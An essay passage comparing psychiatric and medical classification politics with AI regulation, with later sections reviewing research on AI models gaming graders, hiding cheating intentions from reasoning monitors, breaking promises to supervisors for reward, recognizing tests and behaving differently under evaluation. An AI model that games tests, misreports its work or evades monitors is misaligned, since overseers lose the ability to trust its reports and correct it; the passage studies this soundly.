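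The protests improved the classification by forcing psychiatrists to consider evidence they had ignored and to define "disorder". The APA then made the classification worse by conceding to the protesters' opponents. It replaced homosexuality with "sexual orientation disturbance", a diagnosis for people who were unhappy about being attracted to their own sex, and renamed it "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in DSM-III. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height also had a mental disorder. The APA dropped the diagnosis in 1987. The ICD kept several categories based on sexual orientation for longer, until a WHO working group found no evidence that they helped anyone choose a treatment and recommended deleting them, as *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation* explains.

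### Gender incongruence and old age

Transgender people's interests were harder to serve, because many wanted to lose a psychiatric label but needed a diagnosis to get treatment. Without a diagnostic code, a clinic may be unable to bill an insurer for hormones or surgery. ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among mental disorders. In ICD-11, WHO replaced it with "gender incongruence", which it put in a new chapter on sexual health. Crocq (2022), in *How gender dysphoria and incongruence became medical diagnoses*, notes that the ICD-11 diagnosis no longer requires distress or impairment, but DSM-5's diagnosis of gender dysphoria still does.

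*Validity of categories related to gender identity in ICD-11 and DSM-5* (Robles, Keeley and Vega-Ramirez, 2022) found that requiring distress or impairment made the diagnosis less accurate. But everyone in the study was seeking medical procedures, so the result may not hold for transgender people who don't want treatment.

The people affected disagreed. *Gender Incongruence of Childhood* reports a survey of 628 people in the Netherlands, Belgium and Britain, most of them transgender people or their relatives. Of the transgender respondents, 42.9 percent thought that if the childhood diagnosis left the mental health chapter, it should leave the ICD altogether, while 33.6 percent wanted to keep it. WHO kept it, although the case for doing so was weaker than for adults because children don't receive hormones or surgery before puberty.

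Organized groups took opposing sides in the dispute over old age. Zhavoronkov and Bhullar (2015), in *Classifying aging as a disease in the context of ICD-11*, argued that a usable set of codes for aging would lead to new treatments and business models. Zhavoronkov worked at Insilico Medicine, an AI drug discovery company, and Bhullar at the drug company Novartis. The University of Oxford's *ICD-11 and an argument about “old age”* explains that companies had a commercial interest because they need an ICD code to register a new drug. The codes for aging were meant to attract investment in treatments that didn't yet exist, whereas East Asian clinicians had wanted a code for gaming disorder because they already had patients with it.

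WHO proposed renaming ICD-10's code for "senility" as "old age" and adding a code for "ageing-related" conditions, which it defined as the result of "pathological processes". The longevity campaigners were delighted, and the International Longevity Alliance took much of the credit in *Aging is a part of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-11)*.

Groups for older people were appalled, especially in Brazil, where they campaigned under the slogan "old age is not a disease". Rabheru, Byles and Kalache, in *How “old age” was withdrawn as a diagnosis from ICD-11* (2022), describe how they and other campaigners met WHO's committee in October 2021 and suggested alternatives. WHO replaced "old age" with "ageing associated decline in intrinsic capacity", and "pathological" with "biological".

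It is harder to say whether this made the ICD better. The campaigners reasonably feared that a doctor who could write "old age" would stop looking for an illness to treat. But Rabheru and colleagues give no figures for how often this happens, and they say that doctors had rarely used the "senility" code in the previous three decades. They also accept that WHO never meant to call age a disease. The new term is more precise but much clumsier, and doctors haven't given up the old one. When Queen Elizabeth II died in September 2022, her death certificate gave the cause as old age.

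### A charge of ideology

In August 2025 America First Legal Foundation told the Supreme Court that the DSM is "infected by ideology". Stephen Miller, an adviser to President Trump, had founded the group in 2021. Its brief supported Alabama in *Hamm v. Smith*, the death penalty case about IQ scores, and attacked the American Psychiatric Association, the American Psychological Association and the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities.

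Part of the charge is true. All three groups have taken positions against the death penalty or its use. The psychiatrists called for a moratorium in 2020, and in 2022 the psychologists' association voted 161 to 7 for a resolution against executing people for crimes committed between the ages of 18 and 20. That resolution stresses how immature people of that age are. The brief contrasts it with the two associations' argument in another case that adolescents can be mature enough to consent to gender transition. Deciding to transition differs from deciding to commit a crime, since a patient can take months over the decision with doctors and parents, while many crimes are impulsive. But a judge could fairly ask the associations to explain the difference between their positions.

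America First Legal Foundation had much less evidence that these views had changed the diagnosis of intellectual disability. It wrote in its summary that there is "no reason to think" that ideology had not spread to the manuals, which leaves the other side to prove that it had not. It also pointed out that the groups disagree about how to diagnose the condition. This disagreement is a good reason for a court not to speak of a medical consensus, but it counts against the idea that a shared ideology dictated the definition.

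To show that ideology had distorted the definition, a critic would need to find a change that let more prisoners qualify and that clinicians couldn't justify for their other patients. Critics of the homosexuality diagnosis have evidence of this kind. Psychiatrists kept a diagnosis that matched the moral views of their time, and when they finally stated a general rule for what counts as a disorder, the diagnosis didn't satisfy it.

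### Companies that draft their own test

AI companies have a more direct interest in the lists than most DSM contributors had in drug sales. The preface to GB/T 45654-2025, a standard from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration, names 41 drafting organizations. Twenty-three are companies, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, whose products have to pass the standard's tests. The others are universities, laboratories and state bodies, among them a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

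The pass mark stayed at 90 percent from the technical document of February 2024 to the final standard, so there is no sign there that the companies used their seats to make the test easier. The translators at CSET note that the final version has much more detail than the draft of May 2024 on keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data, which makes training more expensive. Companies might still have prevented a higher mark, and nobody has published a record of who argued for what. Large companies can also profit from strict rules, because a team that rewrites test questions every month is a small expense for Alibaba but a large one for a new competitor.

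The groups missing from the list may matter more. None of the 41 organizations represents consumers, patients or people who face discrimination. The ICD's drafters changed "old age" because older people's groups objected, but the Chinese standard has no such group among its drafters to point out when a category works badly for the people it is meant to protect.

### Which risks Europe made mandatory

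The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the GPAI Code as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chaired one of them. Nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics and rights groups, could comment on the drafts. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs, which the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory criticized as privileged access.

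The main argument about the list concerned which risks every signatory with a highly capable model would have to assess. The first draft, in November 2024, named six:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- automated AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination

By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination had moved to a second list of risks that companies might consider, along with other threats to fundamental rights such as loss of privacy. Automated AI research was also no longer on the mandatory list, and the final Code treats it as a capability that can lead to other risks. The remaining four became the mandatory risks of July 2025.

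Industry groups had argued that the Code shouldn't go beyond the AI Act, which defines systemic risks as those specific to the most capable models. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants as easily as a new one, so on this reading discrimination doesn't belong on the list. Discrimination also does most of its harm in particular products, such as hiring software, where other laws apply.

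Rights groups replied that the Act's definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act made the same point in a March 2025 letter to the Commission. They called it "dangerous" and "undemocratic" for a code of practice to narrow a law that legislators had agreed on.

The legislators had the better reading of the definition's list of harms, and the companies had the better reading of the phrase about capable models. The final Code partly reversed the earlier change. A company must now consider fundamental rights when it draws up its own list of possible risks, and discriminatory bias is one of the ten propensities. But the company decides whether these risks are serious enough to assess in full, whereas it must always fully assess the risk of cyberattacks.

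As with the DSM payments, the order of events doesn't prove that lobbying caused the change. The chairs may have found the argument about capable models convincing. But the Code is voluntary, so the companies could refuse to sign it, a form of influence that no drug company had over the DSM. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said in February 2025 that the company wouldn't sign the Code in its current form, and in July Meta refused to sign the final version. A code that most large developers rejected would have been of little use to the Commission, so even drafters with no ties to industry had a reason to meet the companies' objections.

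### Washington defines neutrality

The US government has taken a position on which values a model should express. In the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", of July 23, 2025, President Trump told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes admitting uncertainty. Ideological neutrality means that developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order's examples of bias include an image tool that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers, which matches the Gemini incident of 2024.

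Much of this is easy to defend. An official who asks a chatbot to summarize a bill should know whether the vendor has told it to favor one party. The problem is the choice of examples. The order names one ideology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and no counterpart on the right. It then lists concepts it associates with DEI, including unconscious bias, systemic racism and "transgenderism".

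Suppose a federal employee asks a model whether unconscious bias affects hiring. Psychologists disagree about how well tests of unconscious bias predict behavior, and a truthful answer would describe that disagreement. But a vendor that wants to keep its contract might prefer the model to dismiss the idea of unconscious bias. Similarly, a model that cites ICD-11 to explain gender incongruence is reporting an official medical classification, but the order treats a closely related subject as part of an ideology.

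The White House budget office turned the order into purchasing rules in a memorandum of December 11, 2025, and agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procedures. New contracts for language models must make compliance with the two principles a condition of eligibility and payment, so the principles became a regulatory standard. But the memorandum includes no minimum score. Vendors mainly have to supply documents, such as a description of the model and its acceptable uses, and give users a way to report biased answers. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for many agencies, proposed a standard clause that would put the order's language about "ideological dogmas" into AI contracts.

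An official who has to enforce such a clause will need a test, and the companies have already written some. In November 2025 Anthropic published one with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair request the same task from opposing political viewpoints, and a Claude model grades whether the two answers are equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent, slightly behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (97 percent) and xAI's Grok 4 (96 percent). The test measures equal treatment, which can conflict with truth-seeking when one side of a dispute has the facts wrong. An agency that adopted the test would also adopt Anthropic's choice of which disputes have two sides worth treating equally.

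The American and Chinese governments have both written their own politics into a list. The American rule covers only what the government buys, so a company can keep selling the same model to everyone else. A Chinese company that fails the required test may be unable to offer its service to the public at all.

### Experts who work for the companies

Alan Schatzberg, who edited the DSM chapter on movement disorders caused by medication, told The Transmitter that it would be hard, if not impossible, to revise the manual without experts who have industry ties. But Cosgrove told The Hospitalist that every medical field has hundreds of experts without such ties.

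Schatzberg's argument is stronger for AI than for psychiatry. A psychiatrist who takes no money from drug companies still sees patients, but an AI researcher outside the companies usually can't see how a leading model was trained or examine its internal activity. Drafters without this knowledge might require tests that don't work. Still, companies cause much of the shortage of outside experts by keeping the information private, and a government can reduce it by requiring them to give outside researchers access. The need for experts also doesn't mean that they must make the decisions.

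Disclosure is the easiest of the three remedies medicine has tried, and it has done little to reduce conflicts of interest. In *A Comparison of DSM-IV and DSM-5 Panel Members' Financial Associations with Industry*, Cosgrove and Krimsky (2012) found no reduction in financial ties to industry after the APA introduced its disclosure policy for DSM-5. The share of task force members with ties to drug companies rose from 57 percent for DSM-IV to nearly 70 percent for DSM-5, according to the *PLoS Medicine* editorial *Does Conflict of Interest Disclosure Worsen Bias?* (2012).

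The editorial also warns that disclosure can make bias worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain and colleagues, advisers earned more if the people they advised overestimated the value of a jar of coins. The advisers exaggerated the value more when they knew those people had been told about this incentive, perhaps because they felt the warning excused them.

Secrecy also causes problems, though. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems written for the research group Epoch AI. The two kept the arrangement quiet until December 2024, when OpenAI used the results to promote its o3 model. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI could still check the result with problems that OpenAI had never seen, so Branford and Kraft go too far when they say such a deal invalidates the very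 idea of evaluation. But readers needed to know about the funding to realize that anyone should check.

The second remedy, a payment cap, seems to have worked for the leaders of the DSM revision, if $196 and $793 are typical. It would need a different form for AI, because a company's own employees would exceed any cap, and a former employee might receive no payments but own shares worth millions. A useful rule for AI drafters would have to cover shares as well as income.

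Under the third remedy, experts with ties give advice but don't vote. Davis and colleagues recommend this for the DSM when no independent expert is available. The American College of Chest Physicians tried a version of it for its 2012 guideline on preventing blood clots. It put specialists in research methods in charge and barred experts with serious conflicts from voting. The new edition made far fewer strong recommendations than the previous one, but it also used stricter standards for evidence, so the voting rule may not explain the drop.

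Rules like these also need enforcement. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* looked at 41 medical organizations that required most members of a guideline committee to be free of conflicts of interest. Twenty-five had nevertheless published a guideline for which most committee members disclosed ties to industry.

The GPAI Code came close to the third remedy, since independent experts wrote it and companies only advised. China let companies help write its standard. Yet Europe's mandatory list got shorter, while China's pass mark stayed the same. One explanation is that European companies could refuse to sign, while Chinese companies can't easily avoid their government's security assessment. If that is right, being able to refuse matters more than helping to write the rules. If China revises its standard by the end of 2028, companies will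 again make up more than half of the organizations drafting it, but the pass mark will be no lower than 90 percent. If the Commission revises the Code by then and it is still voluntary, large-scale discrimination will not return to the list of risks that every signatory must assess.

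## How developers and models adapt to the categories

A company that cannot rewrite an official list or refuse to sign it can still change its score. American hospitals learned this in the 1980s, when Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, began paying them by diagnosis.

### A price for each diagnosis

Medicare used to reimburse hospitals for the cost of each patient's care, which gave them little reason to save money. Hospitals now assign each stay to one of several hundred diagnosis-related groups and receive a fixed price for that group. A hospital that treats a pneumonia patient for less than that price keeps the difference. This rewards efficient care, but it also rewards choosing a higher-priced group, so that Medicare pays more for the same care. NBER's *How Hospitals Respond to Changes in Medicare Reimbursements* calls this practice upcoding.

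A rise in expensive diagnoses doesn't prove upcoding, because patients may have become sicker. Dafny (2005), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used a rule change to separate the two explanations. Many diagnosis groups came in pairs, with a better-paid group for patients who had complications or were over 69 and another for younger patients without complications. In 1988 Medicare dropped the age rule and recalculated the prices, which made recording a complication much more valuable for some diagnoses but only slightly more for others. There was no medical reason for complications to become more common in exactly the diagnoses where recording them now paid best, so a rise there had to come from the hospitals.

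The reform caused large price changes for 43 percent of Medicare admissions. Hospitals responded mainly by moving patients into the codes whose prices had risen most, and for-profit hospitals did this more than others. But Dafny found little evidence that hospitals admitted more patients with the better-paid diagnoses or treated them more intensively.

Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner found a similar pattern for pneumonia and other lung infections. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the highest-paying group rose by 10 percentage points at nonprofit hospitals, 23 points at for-profit hospitals, and 37 points at hospitals that converted to for-profit ownership.

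### Fraud, fuller records and sicker patients

False recording is easiest to show when the label depends on a physical measurement, such as a newborn's weight. In 2003 German hospitals began to receive much more money for babies below certain weights. Hendrik Jürges and Juliane Köberlein estimated that by 2010 hospitals had recorded at least 12,000 premature babies in too light a weight class and had gained more than €100 million.

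Hospitals can also earn more by recording accurate details they used to leave out, but this takes effort, and some hospitals do it badly. After a 2008 reform, a hospital could raise its Medicare revenue by about 2 percent if it always specified which type of heart failure a patient had. Adam Sacarny found that hospitals captured only about half of this money, largely because many struggled to get the details from their doctors.

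Sometimes recorded severity rises because patients really are sicker. Grace Carter, Joseph Newhouse and Daniel Relles compared hospitals' codes with the codes expert coders gave the same records. They attributed about a third of the increase in recorded severity between 1986 and 1987 to upcoding, though with a wide margin of error.

The largest current dispute concerns Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays private insurers a monthly amount for each member, and more for members with serious diagnoses. MedPAC's *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), a report by the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, estimates that the government will spend $76 billion, or 14 percent, more on these members in 2026 than it would in ordinary Medicare. According to Word & Brown's *CMS Paying More for Medicare Advantage Patients Compared to Traditional Enrollees* (2026), the commission's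 staff attributed about $22 billion of this, less than a third, to how insurers code diagnoses. Spending is also higher because insurers attract people who cost less than expected from their diagnoses.

Some of the insurers' extra diagnoses behind the $22 billion may be correct, because doctors in ordinary Medicare earn most of their fees from the services they provide and have less reason to record every condition. MedPAC concedes that the available data often aren't enough to separate the causes. Buck's memo *MedPAC* (2026), written for a group that campaigns for Medicare Advantage, cites a government analysis that puts the coding difference at only 1.5 to 2 percent. Even that difference implies $8 billion to $11 billion a year, since ordinary Medicare would have spent roughly $550 billion on these members.

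Diagnoses that lead to no care are better evidence of false or useless labels. In 2024 the health department's inspector general estimated that insurers received $7.5 billion for 2023 based on diagnoses found only in health assessments and related chart reviews. Either those diagnoses were wrong or seriously ill people went untreated.

The excess has fallen from 21 percent in 2023. Better Medicare Alliance's *MedPAC Analysis Highlights Progress, Still Needs to Account for Differences in Medicare* (2026) attributes the latest drop to new data and a revised payment formula. That formula removed more than 2,000 diagnosis codes, including some that insurers recorded much more often than ordinary doctors did. This reduced the reward for upcoding without requiring officials to prove that any particular diagnosis was false.

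### When a diagnosis changes the patient

In the 1990s the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking argued that some psychiatric labels change the people who receive them. Patients learn what the label means and start to behave differently, and doctors then revise the description to fit the changed patients. Hacking called this a looping effect. A patient's pneumonia, by contrast, doesn't change when the hospital picks a better-paid code for it.

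Hacking's best-known example was multiple personality, in which a patient seems to have several distinct identities. Doctors had reported very few cases for decades before 1973, when a best-selling book told the story of "Sybil", a patient with 16 personalities. DSM-III made the condition an official diagnosis in 1980, and therapists soon diagnosed thousands of people. The symptoms also changed as therapists came to expect many personalities. Early patients typically had two or three, but Hacking wrote that within a decade the average was 17.

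Looping could explain this history, but therapists may instead have begun to notice a condition they used to miss, or to see it in unhappy patients who would once have received another diagnosis. When Jiri Modestin surveyed Swiss psychiatrists in 1992, most had never seen a case, but three had each seen more than 20. Those three may have been unusually good at finding such patients, too quick to diagnose them, or likely to encourage the symptoms, and only the last of these would be looping.

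To prove a loop, a researcher would have to show that the label changed the patients and that those changes then altered the label. Nobody can test this by raising two similar groups of people, one in a world with the diagnosis and one in a world without it.

### Relabeling and retraining

An AI developer that assesses its own model can do what the hospitals did, by judging borderline answers leniently. It can also change the model to fit the category, which a hospital can't do with its patients. If a regulator penalizes flattery, the developer can collect flattering answers, train the model to avoid them and repeat the test until the model passes. The developer therefore controls both the label and the model it describes, whereas in medicine the hospital controls upcoding and looping depends on the patient.

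The retraining is often what the regulator wants, but a model's score can improve even if it still misbehaves in situations that the tests don't cover. Suppose a model tells users that it has checked its work when it hasn't, and an evaluator catches this in 20 percent of test tasks. After training, the evaluator catches nothing. The model may now check its work, or it may still skip the checks in the kinds of task that the evaluator doesn't test. The score is the same in both cases, just as a patient's temperature can be normal because the infection has cleared or because aspirin has lowered the fever.

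In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that they had trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model largely stopped stating such intentions but still cheated often. As a result, when the monitor found few such intentions, this was no longer evidence that the model was honest.

### Training a model to please its grader

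Developers now train models heavily with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and an automatic grader rewards the successful attempts. The training strengthens whatever earned the reward. A model might learn to do what its developers intended, or to work out what the grader rewards and do that. As long as the grader rewards the intended behavior, nobody can tell which the model has learned by watching it work.

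Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, developed a way to tell whether a model favors its grader or its users. They trained copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, about what different parties prefer. One copy's documents said that OpenAI's grader rewards one style of code and that users prefer another, and a second copy's documents said the reverse. If both copies write code in the style the grader supposedly rewards, the model is favoring the grader.

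The documents had to give the two parties conflicting preferences. In early trials, models that read about only one party's preference sometimes inferred that everyone else shared it, so a change in style didn't show whose preference the model was trying to satisfy.

The researchers applied the method to four saved stages of one training run for OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later stages sided more with the grader against users, against OpenAI's leadership and against European law. Results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set any two of the other parties against each other, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to whatever it read about authorities.

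A further test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then gave it a programming task that it could finish only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks and leaders who want honesty, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want finished tasks.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finished tasks | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
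|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The odds of breaking the promise were therefore about twice as high in the first condition at the early stage, and about 68 times as high at the late stage:

$$\frac{0.40/0.60}{0.24/0.76}\approx 2.1 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.87/0.13}{0.09/0.91}\approx 68$$

The late model broke the promise nearly 87 percent of the time before it read any of the documents. That rate hardly changed when the model read about a grader that rewards results, but it changed a great deal when the grader was described as rewarding honesty. This would make sense if the model had already learned in training that graders reward finished tasks.

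Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained by rewarding code that passed tests. Both models had learned to pass the tests by cheating. After this training, the average shift toward the grader's preferred style rose from 33 percentage points to 86 for the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, so the same kind of training can have very different effects.

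The evidence for a trend over time comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. OpenAI's customers never used these versions of o3, and the documents may have changed the models in ways the researchers didn't intend. The result is still directly relevant to official lists, because if a developer trains a model against a regulator's test, the model may learn which behavior the regulator rewards without learning to behave that way when nobody is grading.

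### How often models recognize a test

A model can behave differently under test only if some cue distinguishes the test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart. It asked each model up to five questions about the origin of each of 746 records of chats and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect recognition would give 1.

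The 12 models scored from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). The newest model from each company tested (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) scored higher than that company's older ones. All 12 date from early 2026 or before, so current models can probably do better.

These figures measure what models can do when asked, and Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted. The style of the records also affected the scores. Every model found records written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, and which model wrote a record explained 11 percent of the variation in how test-like it seemed. An evaluator who mixed records from different companies could therefore mistake a difference in writing style for a model's recognition of a test.

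Models seldom mention that they might be in a test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found internal activity in all six open models they studied that distinguished benchmark questions from real conversations, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet on an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers contained no sign that the model had recognized a test. The internal activity also barely predicted which questions would lead a model to mention one.

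Other studies also find that models rarely say they suspect they are being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found such remarks extremely rare, but adds that models are probably sometimes aware without saying so. But the rate depends heavily on the model and the test. Heidari and colleagues mention that one of Anthropic's models commented so often on being tested that an outside evaluator considered the results unreliable and declined to give a verdict.

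A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) directly strengthened or weakened the internal signal of test awareness. This changed how models responded to safety tests, but the effect differed from model to model. Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that the programmer it was attacking was simulated, so recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it would be in real use. Because the effect varies, evaluators can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

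### Whether text about bad AI makes AI worse

Models learn from text, and much of the text about AI describes it lying, scheming or seizing power. If models imitate these descriptions, a published list of AI disorders could help cause the disorders it names. This would be the first half of Hacking's loop, and researchers have run experiments to test it.

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, preliminary work that Anthropic published in January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on invented documents about Claude's supposed tendency to cheat for reward. The documents discussed cheating but contained no examples of it. In the largest model, cheating rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent of responses. Documents that described Claude as never cheating lowered it to 3.5 percent. Realistic further training of the kind that turns a raw model into an assistant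 removed nearly all of the most harmful effects, though some small ones remained.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch that differed only in the text about AI they learned from. The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make its successor loyal to its developers or to itself. Some scenarios covered the same topics as the documents added to the training data, and others covered topics those documents left out.

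| Training text | Bad choices, topics in the documents | Bad choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Ordinary writing about AI seems to have some effect, because removing it from the training data reduced models' bad choices by 14 to 18 percentage points. But adding millions of documents about misbehaving AI raised bad choices by only six points, and only on topics the documents covered. After further training, the model given those documents made fewer bad choices than the one given ordinary text. Timing matters, though, because some models given such documents only near the end of their basic training stayed worse.

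Descriptions of good behavior had a much larger effect, and it lasted through further training. After that training, when instructed to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on these descriptions made bad choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues caution that their models were far smaller than commercial ones and answered only questions with two options. A model that picks the good option on such questions might still act badly when carrying out a task.

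A favorable description doesn't always work either. Earlier research found that models trained to cheat on programming tasks can start to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an unsuccessful attempt to prevent this with about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests.

These results give little reason to keep lists of AI disorders secret. Tice and colleagues added documents that made up about 1 percent of the training text, or roughly five billion tokens (words or parts of words). Matching that amount would take 50,000 papers of 100,000 tokens each. The second half of the loop, in which changed models lead researchers to rewrite their categories, is as unproven for AI as it is for patients.

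### What the official schemes can catch

The European and Chinese schemes try to prevent different kinds of gaming. The GPAI Code's definition of deception includes cases where a model detects an evaluation and underperforms. Signatories must minimize the risk of such deception during evaluations, so a developer can't simply accept a low score for a dangerous ability. The developer must make a serious effort to draw the ability out, for example by giving the model better tools or further training.

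That approach suits hidden abilities, because one success proves that the model can do something. Good conduct is harder to verify. If a model behaves honestly in 1,000 tests, more effort by the developer may produce another 1,000 honest answers without showing how the model behaves outside tests. The Code's rule can reveal a difference only if evaluators include situations that the model treats as real use.

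The Code is also vulnerable to lenient labeling because the developer chooses many of the tests and judges many of the results. Its main protection is that signatories must usually also bring in independent outside evaluators, who serve the same purpose as the expert coders who reread the hospital records.

China's GB/T 45654-2025 works better against cruder ways of passing its tests. A model that refused every sensitive question, which is the easiest way to avoid prohibited content, would pass both the 90 percent content test and the test of questions it ought to refuse. The standard therefore requires a third set of at least 500 questions that a model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and religion, and allows it to refuse no more than 5 percent of those sampled. This limit catches blanket refusal almost every time but misses bland answers that avoid the point,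 because they aren't refusals.

Renewing the test questions each month should expose a model that has only memorized the old answers. But providers can write the new questions and run the assessments themselves, so a company could train its model on next month's questions before using them. Renewal would work much better if an outside body wrote the questions and kept them private until the test.

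Models can recognize a test even when its questions are private, because a new question can still look like a test question. *Eval Cooperativeness Mitigates Evaluation Gaming in LLMs* proposes training models not to change their behavior when they recognize a test. In five cases, this closed 70 to 100 percent of the gap between how models behaved under test and how they behaved in apparent real use. The idea is promising, but confirming that it worked still requires a test that the model doesn't recognize.

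Regulators could look for adaptation the way Dafny did, by comparing behavior that counts toward an official score with similar behavior that doesn't. If a regulator set a pass mark for false statements on a published test, researchers would take models released before and after the pass mark was set and give them both the published test and a private one that resembles ordinary use. If developers are fixing the behavior itself, failures should drop by about the same amount on both tests.

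If someone publishes such a comparison by the end of 2028, with at least five models from each period, the percentage drop in failures on the official test should be at least twice the drop on the private one. For example, if failures on the official test fell from 20 to 5 percent, failures on a private test that also started at 20 percent would fall no lower than 12.5 percent.

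## Revising a classification that others depend on

A regulator who learns that developers are gaming a test can replace the test, but replacing the category behind it may be much harder. The APA spent 12 years and $25 million on DSM-5. Its committees initially planned a radical overhaul, but the 2013 manual differed little from the 1994 one. In *Why is the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders so hard to revise?*, the philosopher Rachel Cooper (2015) calls this "lock-in" and compares it to the QWERTY keyboard. Designers chose that layout to stop typewriters from jamming, and people still buy it because they know it, even though modern keyboards don't jam.

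### Why the DSM is hard to replace

American clinicians buy the DSM mainly for the codes that insurers require, and those sales pay for the next edition. DSM-III earned $9.33 million and its 1987 revision earned $16.65 million, of which the APA spent $5 million on DSM-IV, a sum few rivals could afford. Cooper (2024), in *Developing alternatives to the DSM*, notes that many people have tried to create an alternative but hardly anyone has adopted one.

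The APA also has trouble changing the DSM. Researchers select patients by DSM diagnosis, so their data can show whether the criteria for depression need a tenth symptom but reveal little about a completely different system. Schools, insurers and courts also rely on the categories. A revision that most experts want may therefore lack evidence, threaten somebody's benefits or force thousands of organizations to change their software.

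### Personality disorders in the back of the book

DSM-IV divided personality disorders into ten types, such as borderline and antisocial. Most patients who met the criteria for one type also met them for another, and the most common diagnosis was the residual category. Cooper cites a survey of specialists in which 74 percent wanted to replace the categories and 80 percent thought personality problems were a matter of degree. Many favored rating each patient on a set of traits.

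Michael First, who had edited the text of DSM-IV, warned that this would complicate medical records and make older research harder to use. It was also difficult to compare the two systems fairly. Researchers asked clinicians to classify written cases under each system, but the cases had often been written to teach DSM-IV, so they included exactly the facts that the old criteria required.

The DSM-5 working group tried to combine the systems. Its first draft described five personality types in prose and added trait ratings. Supporters of categories objected to losing half the types, and supporters of traits objected that the group had invented its own ratings instead of using tested ones. After a revision, one APA committee found too little evidence for the model and another found it too complicated. The trustees put it in Section III, a part of the manual for "emerging measures and models",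 and reprinted the old criteria in the main text.

The committees had reasonable grounds for keeping the old categories, because the proposal was complicated and largely untested. But it was untested partly because researchers had spent three decades studying those categories. A new system will almost always be rejected if it needs as much evidence as the old one has accumulated.

WHO did make the change in ICD-11, where clinicians rate how severe a personality disorder is and can then describe its traits. But WHO kept an optional "borderline pattern" label after specialists argued that patients needed it to get treatment.

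### Autism and the people already diagnosed

DSM-IV listed Asperger's disorder separately from autism, mainly for people who had learned to speak on time. The DSM-5 working group found that clinicians couldn't reliably tell the two apart, and proposed merging both of them and a related catch-all diagnosis into autism spectrum disorder.

Families feared that some children would not meet the new criteria and would lose therapy or help at school. Several studies of the draft predicted that many would not qualify for a diagnosis. Autism groups organized petitions and flooded the APA with calls and emails, and some states passed laws to preserve insurance coverage for people with the old diagnosis.

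The APA went ahead with the merger but added a note that Cooper calls unprecedented. Under this note, anyone with a "well-established" DSM-IV diagnosis of autism, Asperger's or the residual condition should receive the new diagnosis, whether or not they meet the new criteria.

The note protected people who had planned their lives around a diagnosis, but it also created two standards. Suppose two boys with the same difficulties both narrowly miss the new criteria. The one diagnosed in 2012 keeps his diagnosis, and the one who first sees a doctor in 2014 doesn't get one. Researchers who recruit people with "autism spectrum disorder" may also get a mixture of people diagnosed under the old and new criteria. A New York bill proposed writing the DSM-IV definitions into insurance law for future patients too. The state's psychiatric association objected that legislators shouldn't prevent doctors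 from updating a diagnosis.

### One classification, two deadlines

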